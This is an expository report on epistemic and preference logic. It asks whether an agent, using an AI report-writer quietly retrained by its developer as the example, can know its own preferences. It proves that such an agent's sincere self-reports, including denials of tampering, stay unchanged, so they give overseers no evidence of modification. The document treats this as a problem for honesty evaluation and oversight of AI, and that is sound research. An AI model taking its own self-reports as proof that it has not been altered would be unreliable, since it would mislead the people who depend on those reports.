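# Whether an agent knows its own preferences after they have been changed without its notice

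## What does it mean to be wrong about one's own preferences?

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants. Most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), they usually argue that people know their own minds more securely than they know other things, and that they sometimes do so by a method nobody else can use. Preferences raise some doubt about this view, because an agent can act on its preferences while holding false beliefs about them. This can happen when something changes what the agent prefers but not what it believes it prefers. The agent might be a person, an idealised reasoner in a logical theory, or an AI system that its developers retrain.

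### Preference, belief and self-report

A preference compares two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, "subjective" because it belongs to an agent and doesn't imply that either thing really is better. Logicians write A ≻ B for "the agent prefers A to B", and they define the symbol so that A ≻ B excludes B ≻ A. An agent whose preference has reversed therefore no longer has the old one.

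Behaviourists regard preferences as patterns in an agent's choices. Mentalists regard them as states of mind that lie behind choices, and deny that machines have any. Functionalists identify preferences by the role they play in producing behaviour, so animals and machines could have them. This report uses a definition close to the functionalist one, in which a preference is a ranking of outcomes that governs what an agent chooses, whether or not the agent can state it.

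The dispute affects the value of an agent's answers as evidence of its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people's answers to questions about what they prefer can count either as introspective reports or as more behaviour, on a par with their other choices. If an answer is only behaviour, an agent that names one thing and picks another has behaved inconsistently but has not made a mistake about itself. It can be mistaken only if its answer expresses a belief and its preference is something beyond that belief.

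Suppose an agent that writes reports prefers thorough ones to short ones, and writes thorough ones whenever it can choose. A developer then reverses this preference. The agent keeps all its memories and beliefs, including the belief that it prefers thorough reports, and doesn't suspect that anyone has altered it. When a user asks which kind of report it prefers, it says thorough ones, but when it is next free to choose, it writes a short one.

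The example involves the agent's preference, its belief about that preference, and its self-report, which is what it says when the user asks. The evening before, all three matched. In the morning the agent prefers short reports but still believes it prefers thorough ones, so its self-report matches its belief but not its preference.

### Lies and sincere errors

The agent's answer is a sincere error, though a user who compares it with the short report on the desk might well suspect a lie. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by telling someone else what the speaker believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement need not be false, but the speaker must believe that it is, and the agent believes its answer is true.

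The definition also allows for lies that turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta believes his comrade is hiding with cousins. To mislead his guards, he tells them the man is in the cemetery, and they find him there. The report-writing agent could also tell the truth by accident while trying to lie. The table below covers the morning after the reversal, when the agent in fact prefers short reports, and assumes that the agent wants the user to believe its answer.

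| What the agent believes it prefers | What it answers | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough reports | Thorough | A sincere error |
| Thorough reports | Short | A lie that happens to be true |
| Short reports | Thorough | A lie, and false |
| Short reports | Short | Honest and correct |

An agent with no settled belief does not fit into the table, and definitions of lying differ on whether it lies when it gives a firm answer. In Arnold Isenberg's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is a statement by someone "who does not believe it", so an unsure agent that firmly answers "thorough" would be lying. If a lie must be something the speaker believes to be false, the agent is only overstating its confidence.

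*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, makes a similar distinction. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. By that standard the agent in the example is honest but inaccurate. Finding out what a model believes is difficult, however. *Truthful AI* (2021) called it unclear which beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to language models such as GPT-3. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful, since techniques that examine a model's internal workings can sometimes establish what it takes to be true. Where they cannot, nobody could tell a lie from a sincere error by looking at the answer alone, and the document treats honesty as operationally undefined.

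### Drawing what an agent believes

Possible-worlds models make it easy to see the difference between being unsure of something and being wrong about it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka applied such models to knowledge and belief in 1962. A possible world is one way things might be, described only as fully as the problem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. She considers two worlds possible, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them contains a dog.

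For the report-writing agent, two worlds are enough. Picture two boxes side by side. In the left-hand box, Thorough, the agent prefers thorough reports. In the right-hand box, Short, it prefers short ones. Arrows show what the agent cannot rule out: an arrow from Short to Thorough means that an agent whose real situation is Short regards Thorough as possible. An arrow may also loop back to the box it came from. The agent believes whatever holds in every box that its arrows reach. In symbols, with B for "the agent believes that":

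Bφ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v to which an arrow leads from w.

On the evening before the change, the agent is in the box Thorough, whose only arrow leads back to itself. The agent believes that it prefers thorough reports, and it does. In the morning it is in Short, whose only arrow leads to Thorough, and Thorough keeps its loop. The agent still believes that it prefers thorough reports, because it prefers them in every box it regards as possible. No arrow leads to Short, so the agent doesn't regard the box it is actually in as possible.

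If the agent is unsure instead, arrows lead from Short both to Thorough and back to Short. The agent then believes neither that it prefers thorough reports nor that it prefers short ones. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) calls this "ignorance whether" and contrasts it with "disbelieving ignorance", in which a proposition is true but false in every other world the agent considers. Its example of disbelieving ignorance is a woman who believes that her brother is in Rome when he is not. The altered agent is mistaken about its own preference in the same way.

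A broader notion, "ignorance as unknown truth", requires only that something be true and that the agent consider at least one world where it is false. Unsure and mistaken agents both meet that condition, so saying that an agent "does not know" it prefers short reports leaves out which kind it is. A user would want to know, because an unsure agent has a reason to check its preference, perhaps by looking at what it has recently written, while a mistaken agent sees no reason to.

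An agent can also be ignorant because it has never grasped the subject at all. Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which William III of England could consider whether to avoid a war with France, but not whether to avoid a nuclear war. The report-writing agent, by contrast, understands the question but gives the wrong answer.

### Why beliefs can be false and knowledge cannot

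In the models, an attitude can be false in a world only if that world has no loop, meaning an arrow from the world to itself. On one common reading, arrows for knowledge connect worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. Nobody can tell a world apart from itself, so every world has a loop. An agent knows whatever holds in all the worlds its arrows reach, and since these include the world it is in, whatever it knows is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hintikka and many later logicians distinguish belief from knowledge by its lack of this guarantee.

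Fan (2024), in *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, studies an operator for being wrong about something. An agent is wrong about φ when φ is false at the agent's world but true at every world its arrows reach from there. An agent therefore cannot be wrong in this sense at a world with a loop, because one of the arrows leads back to the world where φ is false. The altered agent can be wrong at Short only because Short has no loop.

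An agent can stop regarding the actual situation as possible without any lapse in reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes private announcements, in which one agent learns something and the others do not consider it possible that anyone has learned anything. The others may then no longer regard the actual situation as possible. A developer who changes an agent's preferences overnight without its notice has a similar effect on the agent, except that the change alters a fact about the agent instead of passing on information.

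Since beliefs can be false, logicians usually give belief weaker rules than knowledge. S5, the strongest common system for knowledge, guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) explains that many researchers reject S5 for belief and use KD45, which permits false beliefs. KD45 still requires the agent to have consistent beliefs and complete access to what it believes.

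### Access to one's beliefs and access to one's preferences

Logicians express this access to one's own beliefs through two principles:

- **Positive introspection:** if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it (Bφ → BBφ).
- **Negative introspection:** if the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not believe it (¬Bφ → B¬Bφ).

The altered agent satisfies both. Its only arrow from Short leads to Thorough, and its only arrow from Thorough leads back to Thorough, so it has the same beliefs in the box where it is as in the box where it thinks it is. It believes that it prefers thorough reports, and it believes that it believes this. It does not believe that it prefers short reports, and it believes that it does not believe this.

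Negative introspection is the more contested of these principles, particularly for knowledge, and the altered agent gives a reason to doubt it. If asked whether it *knows* that it prefers thorough reports, the agent would presumably say yes and believe it. Now suppose that negative introspection holds for knowledge, that an agent believes whatever it knows, and that its beliefs are consistent. The agent does not know that it prefers thorough reports, because it does not prefer them. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know this, and so it believes that it does not know. Consistency then prevents it from believing that it does know. Frans Voorbraak showed in 1993 that, under these assumptions, no agent can falsely believe that it knows something. But we would expect an agent unaware that it had been changed to have this kind of false belief. Hintikka rejected negative introspection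 for knowledge on other grounds, and it seems the natural assumption to give up here too.

Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019), in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, observe that computer scientists and game theorists mostly study what agents believe about one another and largely take introspection for granted. They prove that, for belief, adding both introspection principles to the basic logics yields no new conclusions unless an agent reasons directly about its own beliefs. The altered agent's difficulty concerns only itself, and it arises even though both principles hold.

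Preference introspection is the separate principle that if an agent prefers short reports, it believes that it does. This fails at Short, where the agent prefers short reports but its only arrow leads to a box where it prefers thorough ones, so it believes that it prefers thorough reports.

The drawing also shows why introspection about preferences can fail while introspection about beliefs is perfect. Introspection about beliefs depends only on how the arrows are arranged, so an arrangement that guarantees it does so whatever is written inside the boxes. The preference is part of what is inside the box, just as the hen is part of what is in Zoe's yard. Guaranteeing preference introspection therefore requires a further rule, that no arrow runs between boxes with different preferences, and formal theories often include an axiom to this effect. Without it, a user could ask the agent whether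 it believes that it prefers thorough reports, and whether it is certain that it believes this, and receive correct answers to both without learning that the agent is wrong about its preference.

Philosophers call an agent *infallible* about a mental state if it cannot be mistaken in thinking that it is in that state, and *omniscient* if it knows about the state whenever it is in it. An agent that is unsure what it prefers is not omniscient, but it has no belief on the matter that could be mistaken. The altered agent is neither infallible nor omniscient. Few if any philosophers now think we are infallible or omniscient about all our mental states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple counterexample to both claims. Kate's therapist, whom she trusts, tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him although she in fact trusts her mother. In an older version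 of the entry, Kate is wrong about a desire instead, and fails to realise that she wants to live in the city.

One can reply that Kate went wrong by relying on someone else's word, and that beliefs formed by introspection might still be infallible. The report-writing agent makes this reply harder to defend, because it may have formed its belief by introspection the evening before. Unlike Kate's belief, which was false from the start, the agent's was true until the developer changed its preference. The claim that introspection is infallible survives only if it covers what an agent finds when it examines its preference now, and not what it remembers finding earlier.

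## Why do formal theories assume that agents know what they prefer?

Formal theories of preference usually assume, without argument, that agents know what they prefer. Some state this as an axiom. In others it follows from how the theory represents preferences, so a logician can adopt the assumption without considering whether it is true. To describe an agent that is wrong about its own preferences, a logician has to find where the theory makes this assumption and remove it while keeping the rest of the theory intact.

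### A logic of knowledge and preference

Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, put an agent's knowledge and its preferences into one model, which makes it possible to ask whether the agent knows what it prefers. The model has a set of possible worlds and two relations between them:

- **s ~ t** means that the agent cannot tell s and t apart. This is an equivalence relation: it holds between every world and itself, it runs in both directions, and if the agent cannot tell s from t or t from u, it cannot tell s from u.
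- **s ≤ t** means that t is at least as good as s for the agent. Every world is at least as good as itself, and if s ≤ t and t ≤ u, then s ≤ u.

When s ≤ t and t ≤ s both hold, the agent is indifferent between the two worlds. When neither holds, it cannot compare them.

"I prefer sunsets to sunrises" can describe simply what is better for the speaker, or an attitude that involves the speaker's beliefs. Van Benthem and Liu choose the simpler reading, so the order ≤ doesn't depend on anything the agent believes. They then use three operators:

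- **Kφ**, "the agent knows that φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world the agent cannot tell apart from it.
- **⟨pref⟩φ** is true at a world if φ is true at some world that is at least as good.
- **Uφ** is true if φ is true at every world in the model.

Van Benthem and Liu warn that ⟨pref⟩φ seems too weak to mean "the agent prefers φ". Every world is at least as good as itself, so ⟨pref⟩φ is true wherever φ is true, even if the agent would much rather φ were false. They get closer to the ordinary meaning by adding U. The formula U(ψ → ⟨pref⟩φ) means that for every world where ψ is true, there is a world at least as good where φ is true. If ψ is "the report is thorough" and φ is "the report is short", it means that whatever thorough report the agent might write, some world with a short report would be at least as good. Combining ⟨pref⟩ with K gives a simple account of regret, in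 which the agent knows that φ is false although φ is true in some world at least as good as its own.

In this language, preference introspection is the axiom

⟨pref⟩φ → K⟨pref⟩φ.

It holds in exactly those models that satisfy a condition on the two relations:

for all worlds s, t and u, if s ≤ t and s ~ u, then u ≤ t.

In words, if t is at least as good as s, and the agent cannot tell u from s, then t is at least as good as u. Van Benthem and Liu leave the axiom out of their minimal system. They find it plausible in some settings but give an example in which an ordinary change of preference makes it fail.

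### Asleep or awake

The change in the example is a suggestion. Someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, and her friend says "Let's take a trip!" If she accepts the suggestion, she gives up any preference for staying at home. In the model, a suggestion of φ deletes every link by which a world without φ counts as at least as good as a world with φ. It adds no links and does not change the relation ~. Since she was indifferent, there were links in both directions. Only the link in favour of the trip remains, so she now prefers the trip.

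A model of an agent that cannot tell whether it is asleep or awake has two worlds, Asleep and Awake, with Asleep ~ Awake. If the agent prefers being asleep, we can represent this with the link Awake ≤ Asleep, in addition to a loop from each world to itself. The link leads from Awake to a world where the agent is asleep, and so does the loop at Asleep. So ⟨pref⟩asleep is true at both worlds, which means the agent knows it.

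Someone then suggests that waking life is not so bad, which deletes the link from Awake to Asleep. ⟨pref⟩asleep remains true at Asleep because of the loop, but it is now false at Awake. An agent that is asleep still prefers being asleep, in this sense, but it no longer knows that it does, because it can't rule out being awake.

| Formula | Before, at Asleep | Before, at Awake | After, at Asleep | After, at Awake |
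|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨pref⟩asleep | True | True | True | False |
| K⟨pref⟩asleep | True | True | False | False |
| ⟨pref⟩awake | False | True | False | True |
| U(awake → ⟨pref⟩asleep) | True | True | False | False |

The model contains only one ranking, which is the same whether the agent is asleep or awake, so the agent hasn't lost track of its ranking, although it looks that way. After the suggestion, neither world is at least as good as the other. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, and ⟨pref⟩ compares other worlds with that one. Similarly, a tourist who has memorised the price of every hotel in town but forgotten which one she checked into doesn't know whether any hotel is cheaper than hers.

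### Two consequences of the definitions

The introspection axiom is much stronger than it looks, because in these models it is equivalent to requiring that the agent be indifferent between any two worlds it cannot tell apart. Suppose that s ~ u. Since s ≤ s, taking t = s in the condition on models gives u ≤ s. The relation ~ is symmetric, so the same argument with s and u exchanged gives s ≤ u, and the agent is indifferent between the two worlds. Conversely, suppose the agent is indifferent between any two worlds it cannot tell apart. If s ~ u and s ≤ t, then u ≤ s ≤ t, and so u ≤ t.

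Nobody would want that requirement in general, since a patient waiting for a test result prefers being healthy to being ill even though she can't tell which she is. The agent in the example didn't satisfy the axiom before the suggestion either, because it preferred Asleep to Awake but couldn't tell them apart. It knew that ⟨pref⟩asleep, but it didn't know ⟨pref⟩awake at Awake, where that formula was true. The agent therefore already lacked introspection in some cases, and the suggestion removed it in one more.

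To protect introspection, van Benthem and Liu propose either deleting similar links at worlds the agent cannot distinguish, or counting as "reasonable" only the suggestions that always preserve introspection. It follows from the result above that, if introspection holds beforehand, a suggestion of φ preserves it exactly when the agent always knows whether φ is true. Otherwise there are two indistinguishable worlds, one with φ and one without, and the suggestion deletes one of the two links that made them equally good. By that standard, nobody could reasonably encourage the patient to value her health until she had her results.

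The second consequence is that preferences stated with U are always known:

Uχ → KUχ.

A formula that begins with U concerns every world in the model, so if it is true at one world, it is true at all of them. It is then true at every world the agent cannot rule out, so the agent knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix M* lists the principles needed for both steps among the axioms of van Benthem and Liu's logic. By similar reasoning, if Uχ is false, the agent knows that it is false.

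An agent still knows its preferences after any suggestion, because the resulting model is of the same kind. In the last row of the table, the suggestion changes the agent's ranking so that U(awake → ⟨pref⟩asleep) goes from true to false. The agent knows that the formula is true before the suggestion and false afterwards, while remaining unsure whether it is awake.

Replacing knowledge with belief makes no difference. Suppose that, as with the altered report-writing agent, no arrow leads back to the world the agent is in. A true formula that begins with U is true at every world, including every world the arrows reach, so the agent still believes it. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, it believes no false formula of this kind. Its beliefs about its own ranking would then be correct even if it were wrong about the date or the weather.

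The derivation doesn't depend on whose ranking it is. In a model with several agents, each with one ranking for the whole model, every agent knows every other agent's preferences for the same reason that it knows its own. The modeller has made the rankings fixed features of the situation, and agents in such a model cannot be unsure of anything fixed. The result is therefore not evidence that real people know one another's preferences.

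### Letting the ranking differ from world to world

An agent can be wrong about its ranking only if it can regard as possible a world in which its ranking is different. Each world w therefore needs its own ranking of outcomes, such as a short report and a thorough one. Preference introspection is then the earlier condition on arrows, that the agent has the same ranking in every world it cannot rule out. This condition combines two requirements on any arrow from w to v. The ranking at v must include every comparison in the ranking at w, so that the agent believes it has each preference it has. The ranking at v must also add no other comparisons, so that the agent believes it lacks the preferences it lacks.

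The patient can meet the condition, and so know her preferences, without being indifferent to her health. She considers two worlds possible, one where she is ill and one where she is healthy, and she ranks health above illness in both. So she knows that she prefers health but not whether she is healthy. The altered report-writing agent violates the condition, and so does an agent that is merely unsure which report it prefers.

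A single order could have the same effect if the worlds were described in more detail. Each world would specify both which report the agent writes and which it prefers, and the order would not compare worlds where the agent's preferences differ. The order would then consist of separate pieces, and the agent's preference at a world would depend on the piece containing that world, which is equivalent to using a ranking that differs from world to world.

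Economists already use models of this type. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, follows the economist Stephen Morris in giving an agent a separate preference relation at each state. The agent ranks acts, each of which pays a sum of money that depends on the state. Schipper then derives the agent's knowledge from its preferences. At state w, the agent considers state v possible if changing only the payment at v can affect how it ranks acts. It knows that a claim is true if it doesn't care what an act would pay if the claim were false.

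If we set aside Schipper's agents that have never conceived of some possibilities, two conditions make this kind of knowledge introspective. If state v matters to the agent at state w, and state u matters to it at v, then u must matter at w. And if v and u both matter at w, then u must matter at v. Both conditions concern only which states matter to the agent, not what it wants. It could prefer larger payments at w and smaller ones at v and still satisfy both conditions, as long as the same states mattered to it at w and v. So even in a theory that defines knowledge by preferences, introspection about knowledge does not imply introspection about preferences.

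### Other ways of building the assumption in

A theory can also ensure that an agent knows its preferences by defining them over all the worlds the agent cannot rule out. In *An epistemic logic of preferences* (Naumov and Ovchinnikova, 2023), an agent prefers one statement to another if, among all the worlds it cannot distinguish from the actual one, it prefers those where the first is true to those where the second is. If indistinguishability is an equivalence relation and the ranking of worlds is fixed, the agent compares the same worlds whichever of them is actual. It therefore has the same preference in all of them, and so knows that it has that preference. On this definition, the patient prefers health to illness and knows that she does. Unlike van Benthem and Liu's axiom, the definition lets her prefer one of two worlds she cannot tell apart.

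*If You're Happy, Then You Know It* (Azimipour and Naumov, 2021) defines an agent as happy about φ if it knows that φ, prefers every world where φ is true to every world where it is false, and φ is false in at least one world. The comparison covers all worlds, so its result is the same in each, and the agent also knows that it knows φ. A happy agent therefore knows it is happy.

They illustrate the definition with Sanaz, who may send Pavel a gift. If he receives it, he posts a thank-you note, but the gift or the note can get lost in the mail. When Sanaz has sent the gift and no note comes, she cannot tell which of the two went missing. The note has to reach her for her to be happy that Pavel is happy. But she is uncertain only about the mail. Each of them has one ranking for all four possible courses of events, so Sanaz knows throughout that Pavel would like to receive the gift.

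Lorini's (2021) *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* allows agents to be ignorant of one another's desires, but its definition of desire ensures that each agent knows its own. An agent's information set at a world contains all the worlds it cannot tell apart from that one. The agent desires φ if φ is false at all the least desirable worlds in this set. It has the same information set at every world in the set, so the least desirable worlds are the same, and so are its desires. The agent therefore knows what it desires and what it doesn't. Two constraints in the theory together let an agent compare the desirability of two worlds exactly when they lie in the same information set, but neither constraint makes the agent's desires known to it.

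Two worlds may lie in different information sets for one agent while a second agent can't tell them apart. If the first agent's desires differ between those worlds, the second doesn't know what the first wants. In Lorini's example, two robots or autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each must stop or continue. Each may be unsure what the other wants. Each may also have false beliefs about what the other will do, because an agent's beliefs depend only on the worlds it finds most plausible, and the actual world may not be among them. But neither vehicle can be wrong about its own desires. Lorini treats changes of desire as public but mentions that they could be made private. A private change could go unnoticed by other agents, but not by the agent whose desires changed, as long as the result is still a model of this kind.

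Belief-desire-intention logics, which computer scientists use to describe agents that plan, often represent goals by a further set of arrows. These lead from a world to the worlds in which the agent achieves everything it is aiming at in the first. An agent has the goal φ, written Gφ, if φ is true in all the worlds its goal arrows reach. Since the goal arrows from two worlds can lead to different worlds, this doesn't guarantee that the agent knows its goals. Some of these logics add that guarantee as an axiom, Gφ → BGφ, where B again stands for belief. The axiom requires that if the agent at w regards v as possible, every world its goal arrows reach from v is also one they reach from w. The altered agent breaks this condition. At Short, it regards only Thorough as possible, but its goal arrows lead from Thorough to worlds with thorough reports and from Short to worlds with short ones. Dropping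 the axiom lets the agent be wrong in this way without changing the rest of the logic.

The assumption is also absent from the framework of de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*. Each state contains a list of what each agent explicitly believes. An agent desires something if its list includes the belief that this thing would bring it a reward, and it considers possible every state where all the beliefs on its list are true. Suppose the report-writing agent's list reads:

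- If my report is short, I get a reward.
- I explicitly believe that if my report is thorough, I get a reward.
- I do not explicitly believe that if my report is short, I get a reward.

Because of the first entry, the agent desires a short report, and it has no desire for a thorough one. But the other two entries must be true in every state it considers possible, so in all those states it desires a thorough report and not a short one. The agent is therefore wrong about both desires.

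However, this agent is also wrong about its beliefs, because in this framework a desire is a belief about rewards. De Lima and colleagues point out that one could make beliefs introspective by requiring the agent to have the same list in every state it considers possible. It would then have the same desires in all those states too, and the list above would leave it no state to consider possible. The framework therefore cannot describe the agent from the earlier example, which has full access to its beliefs and is wrong only about its preference. Describing that agent requires a ranking that can vary independently of its beliefs.

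### Testing the reasons for the assumption

In decision theory, one reason is that the question doesn't arise. Schipper explains that states in almost all decision-theoretic models describe physical events and leave out the decision maker's state of mind, which is sensible when people are betting on physical events. Someone choosing between a bet on rain and a bet on sunshine needs beliefs about the weather but none about her own preferences. Such a model includes no beliefs about her preferences that could be right or wrong, so even if it describes her bets well, that isn't evidence that she knows what she prefers. It also cannot describe someone answering a question about her preferences.

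Economists have a related reason to ignore what agents believe about their preferences, because they identify preferences from choices. This is awkward in models where an agent has a different ranking in each state, since an experimenter would have to observe the same agent choosing in several mutually exclusive states. Schipper thinks it more natural to interpret such a model as describing what another player, or the modeller, believes the agent would choose in each state. But on that interpretation, an agent can easily be wrong about itself. An observer who has seen the report-writing agent choose short reports would conclude that it prefers them, while the agent still believes it prefers thorough ones.

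Logicians often appeal instead to ideal rationality. Lorini keeps an agent's beliefs independent of its desires, which rules out wishful thinking, because the theory describes ideal agents, who meet standards of rationality that real people often violate. One could likewise say that an ideal agent knows what it wants. But the altered agent, whose beliefs are consistent, hasn't violated any standard of reasoning. Calling it irrational would blame it for a change it couldn't have noticed. If "ideal" also means knowing one's preferences, then calling an agent ideal restates the assumption without justifying it.

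In game theory, a proof by Lorini does not require players to know their own preferences, though it is natural to think that they must know their own payoffs to choose well. Lorini studies games in which players may not know one another's preferences, choices or beliefs, and proves that if all of them are rational and believe correctly what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium, where no player could get an outcome it ranks higher by changing its action alone. Lorini counts a player as rational if its actual ranking never makes it better to choose something else. The proof uses only the player's ranking at the world where it acts, so it would still hold if each world had its own ranking and a player had a false belief about which one was its own.

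Suppose a developer changes one of the two vehicles overnight so that it would always rather wait than pass. If it correctly expects the other to continue, it stops, and stopping is its best response by its new ranking, even if it still believes that it hates to wait. The theorem requires preferences to govern choice, which they do by the definition of preference used here. An agent does need to know its own preferences when it has to predict what it will choose later. Without that knowledge, the report-writing agent might reserve a whole afternoon for a thorough report that it will not write.

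Another defence is that theorists usually study what agents believe about one another, and Ding and colleagues proved that assuming introspection about beliefs adds no new conclusions to that kind of reasoning. Their result doesn't cover preferences, but one could argue similarly that assuming preference introspection is harmless when nobody reasons about what an agent takes its own preferences to be. That argument doesn't cover a user who asks the report-writing agent which reports it prefers and plans around the answer, because the user is reasoning about what the agent takes its preferences to be.

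The best reason for the assumption is probably that people and machines often describe their preferences correctly, though philosophers dispute how people manage this. That is probably what van Benthem and Liu had in mind when they remarked that introspection seems plausible in some settings. These descriptions would also stay correct through some changes. Suppose an agent has the same ranking in every world it cannot rule out, and a public event then alters the ranking in the same way in each of them. The rankings still agree afterwards, so the agent knows its new preferences as well as it knew the old ones. This supports the assumption for preferences that stay the same or change through events the agent recognises. It doesn't support it for a private modification, which changes the ranking in the actual world but not in the worlds the agent regards as possible.

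## How can a preference change while the belief about it stays the same?

In the two-box drawing of the report-writing agent, we assumed the agent's mistake instead of deriving it. We gave the box Short a single arrow, leading to Thorough, because we supposed that the agent noticed nothing. It would be better to describe only the evening before and what the developer did overnight, then derive what the agent believes in the morning. Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how events change what agents know and believe, has a standard method for this.

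### Describing what the developer did

The method represents an event in much the same way as a situation, with arrows for what each agent cannot rule out. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2018), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, define an event model, which they call an update model, by four components:

- **Events:** a finite set of things that might be taking place.
- **Arrows:** an agent's arrow from event e to event f means that when e takes place, the agent thinks that f may be taking place.
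- **Preconditions:** for each event, a statement that must be true for the event to take place.
- **Postconditions:** for each event and each basic fact, a statement whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of that fact afterwards.

One event, "skip", can always take place and leaves every fact as it was. Only time passes.

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi illustrate their definitions with two players, Anne and Bill, and a coin under a cup. In one case, Anne looks at the coin without changing it and without Bill noticing, so Bill's only arrow from that event leads to skip. In another, Bill turns the coin over without seeing it, and Anne thinks he may have done so. A private modification both changes a fact and goes unnoticed by the agent the fact is about. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi do not discuss such a case, so the model below is a new application of their definitions.

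Let g stand for "the agent prefers thorough reports". The event model has two events, both of which can always take place:

- **change** makes g false and alters nothing else.
- **skip** alters nothing.

The developer can tell change and skip apart, so the developer's only arrow from each event leads back to that event. The agent believes skip is happening in either case, so its only arrow from each event leads to skip.

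### Computing the morning after

An operation called *product update* combines the evening's model with the event model. Its worlds are pairs such as (w, change), which is the world w as it is once change has taken place. Three rules determine the result:

1. The pair (w, e) is a world of the new model if the precondition of e is true at w.
2. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if it had one from w to v and has one from e to f.
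3. A fact is true at (w, e) if the postcondition that e assigns to it was true at w.

In the evening there is one world, w, where g is true, and the agent and the developer each have a loop there. Both events can take place at w, so the morning has two worlds: (w, change), where g is false, and (w, skip), where g is true. The agent had an arrow from w to w and has one from change to skip, so it has an arrow from (w, change) to (w, skip). It has a loop at (w, skip), but none at (w, change) because it has no arrow from change to itself. These derived arrows match the earlier drawing, with (w, change) as Short and (w, skip) as Thorough. The developer has a loop at each world and no other arrows.

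With B for "the agent believes that" and D for "the developer believes that", we can work out the following:

| Statement | In words | At (w, change) | At (w, skip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | The agent prefers thorough reports | False | True |
| Bg | The agent believes that it does | True | True |
| Bg ↔ g | Its belief on the matter is accurate | False | True |
| B(Bg ↔ g) | It believes that this belief is accurate | True | True |
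| Dg | The developer believes that it prefers them | False | True |
| BDg | The agent believes that the developer believes this | True | True |

If the developer made the change, the agent is wrong about its preference, about whether its belief g is correct, and about what the developer thinks of that belief. The developer correctly believes that g is false and that the agent believes g.

The agent also keeps whatever doubts it had. Suppose that in the evening it didn't know whether the user had read its last report. The evening then has two worlds, which the agent can't tell apart, and the morning has four. All the agent's arrows lead to the two that contain skip. It prefers thorough reports in both, but the user has read the last report in only one. So the agent is still unsure whether the user read the report and still certain that it prefers thorough ones.

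### Why no belief changes

The same holds for every belief and every starting situation. The proof uses reduction axioms, which restate a claim about what holds after an event as a claim about what held before it. Write [e]φ for "if e can take place, φ is true afterwards". Van Ditmarsch and Kooi give these axioms for facts and for belief:

[e]p ↔ (pre(e) → post(e)(p))

[e]Bφ ↔ (pre(e) → B[f]φ, for every event f that the agent's arrows reach from e)

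According to the second axiom, the agent believes φ after e exactly when, beforehand, it believed that φ would hold after each of the events it cannot rule out while e takes place. Two further axioms let [e] pass through "not" and "and", with a proviso about the precondition that we can ignore here, because change and skip can always take place. For these two events the axioms come down to:

- [change]g is always false.
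- [skip]p ↔ p, for every fact p.
- [change]Bφ ↔ B[skip]φ.
- [skip]Bφ ↔ B[skip]φ.

The proof has three steps.

1. For every statement φ, [skip]φ ↔ φ. This is true of facts. If it is true of φ and ψ, it is also true of "not φ" and "φ and ψ", since [skip] passes through both. If it is true of φ, it is true of Bφ, because [skip]Bφ is equivalent to B[skip]φ and therefore to Bφ. The same reasoning covers the developer's beliefs, since the developer's only arrow from skip also leads to skip.
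2. Hence B[skip]φ ↔ Bφ.
3. Since [change]Bφ ↔ B[skip]φ, it follows that **[change]Bφ ↔ Bφ**.

After the change, the agent believes φ exactly when it believed φ before. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi do not state this result, but it follows from their axioms alone. Since φ can itself be about beliefs, the agent's opinion of how well it knows itself also stays the same.

The proof doesn't use the postcondition of change, so the agent's beliefs would be the same whether the developer altered one preference, a hundred, or facts unrelated to the agent. They depend only on what the agent takes to be happening. For the developer, the corresponding equivalence is [change]Dφ ↔ D[change]φ, where the postcondition does matter. Since g is false after change in every world, the developer believes afterwards that g is false.

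### What a user learns from the answer

The equivalences for change and skip have the same right-hand side, B[skip]φ, so the agent has the same beliefs after either one. If it answers questions sincerely, by reporting what it believes, it also gives the same answers in both cases, so its answers don't show whether the developer changed it.

Say the user thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer changed the agent overnight. The agent is certain to answer "thorough" either way. By Bayes' theorem, the chance after hearing the answer is 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1), which is still 30 per cent.

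Further questions, such as whether anyone has tampered with the agent, don't help. To represent this question, we can add a fact c, "someone has altered the agent", which change makes true. In the evening the agent believed c was false, so by the result above it still believes this in the morning and will sincerely deny that anyone altered it.

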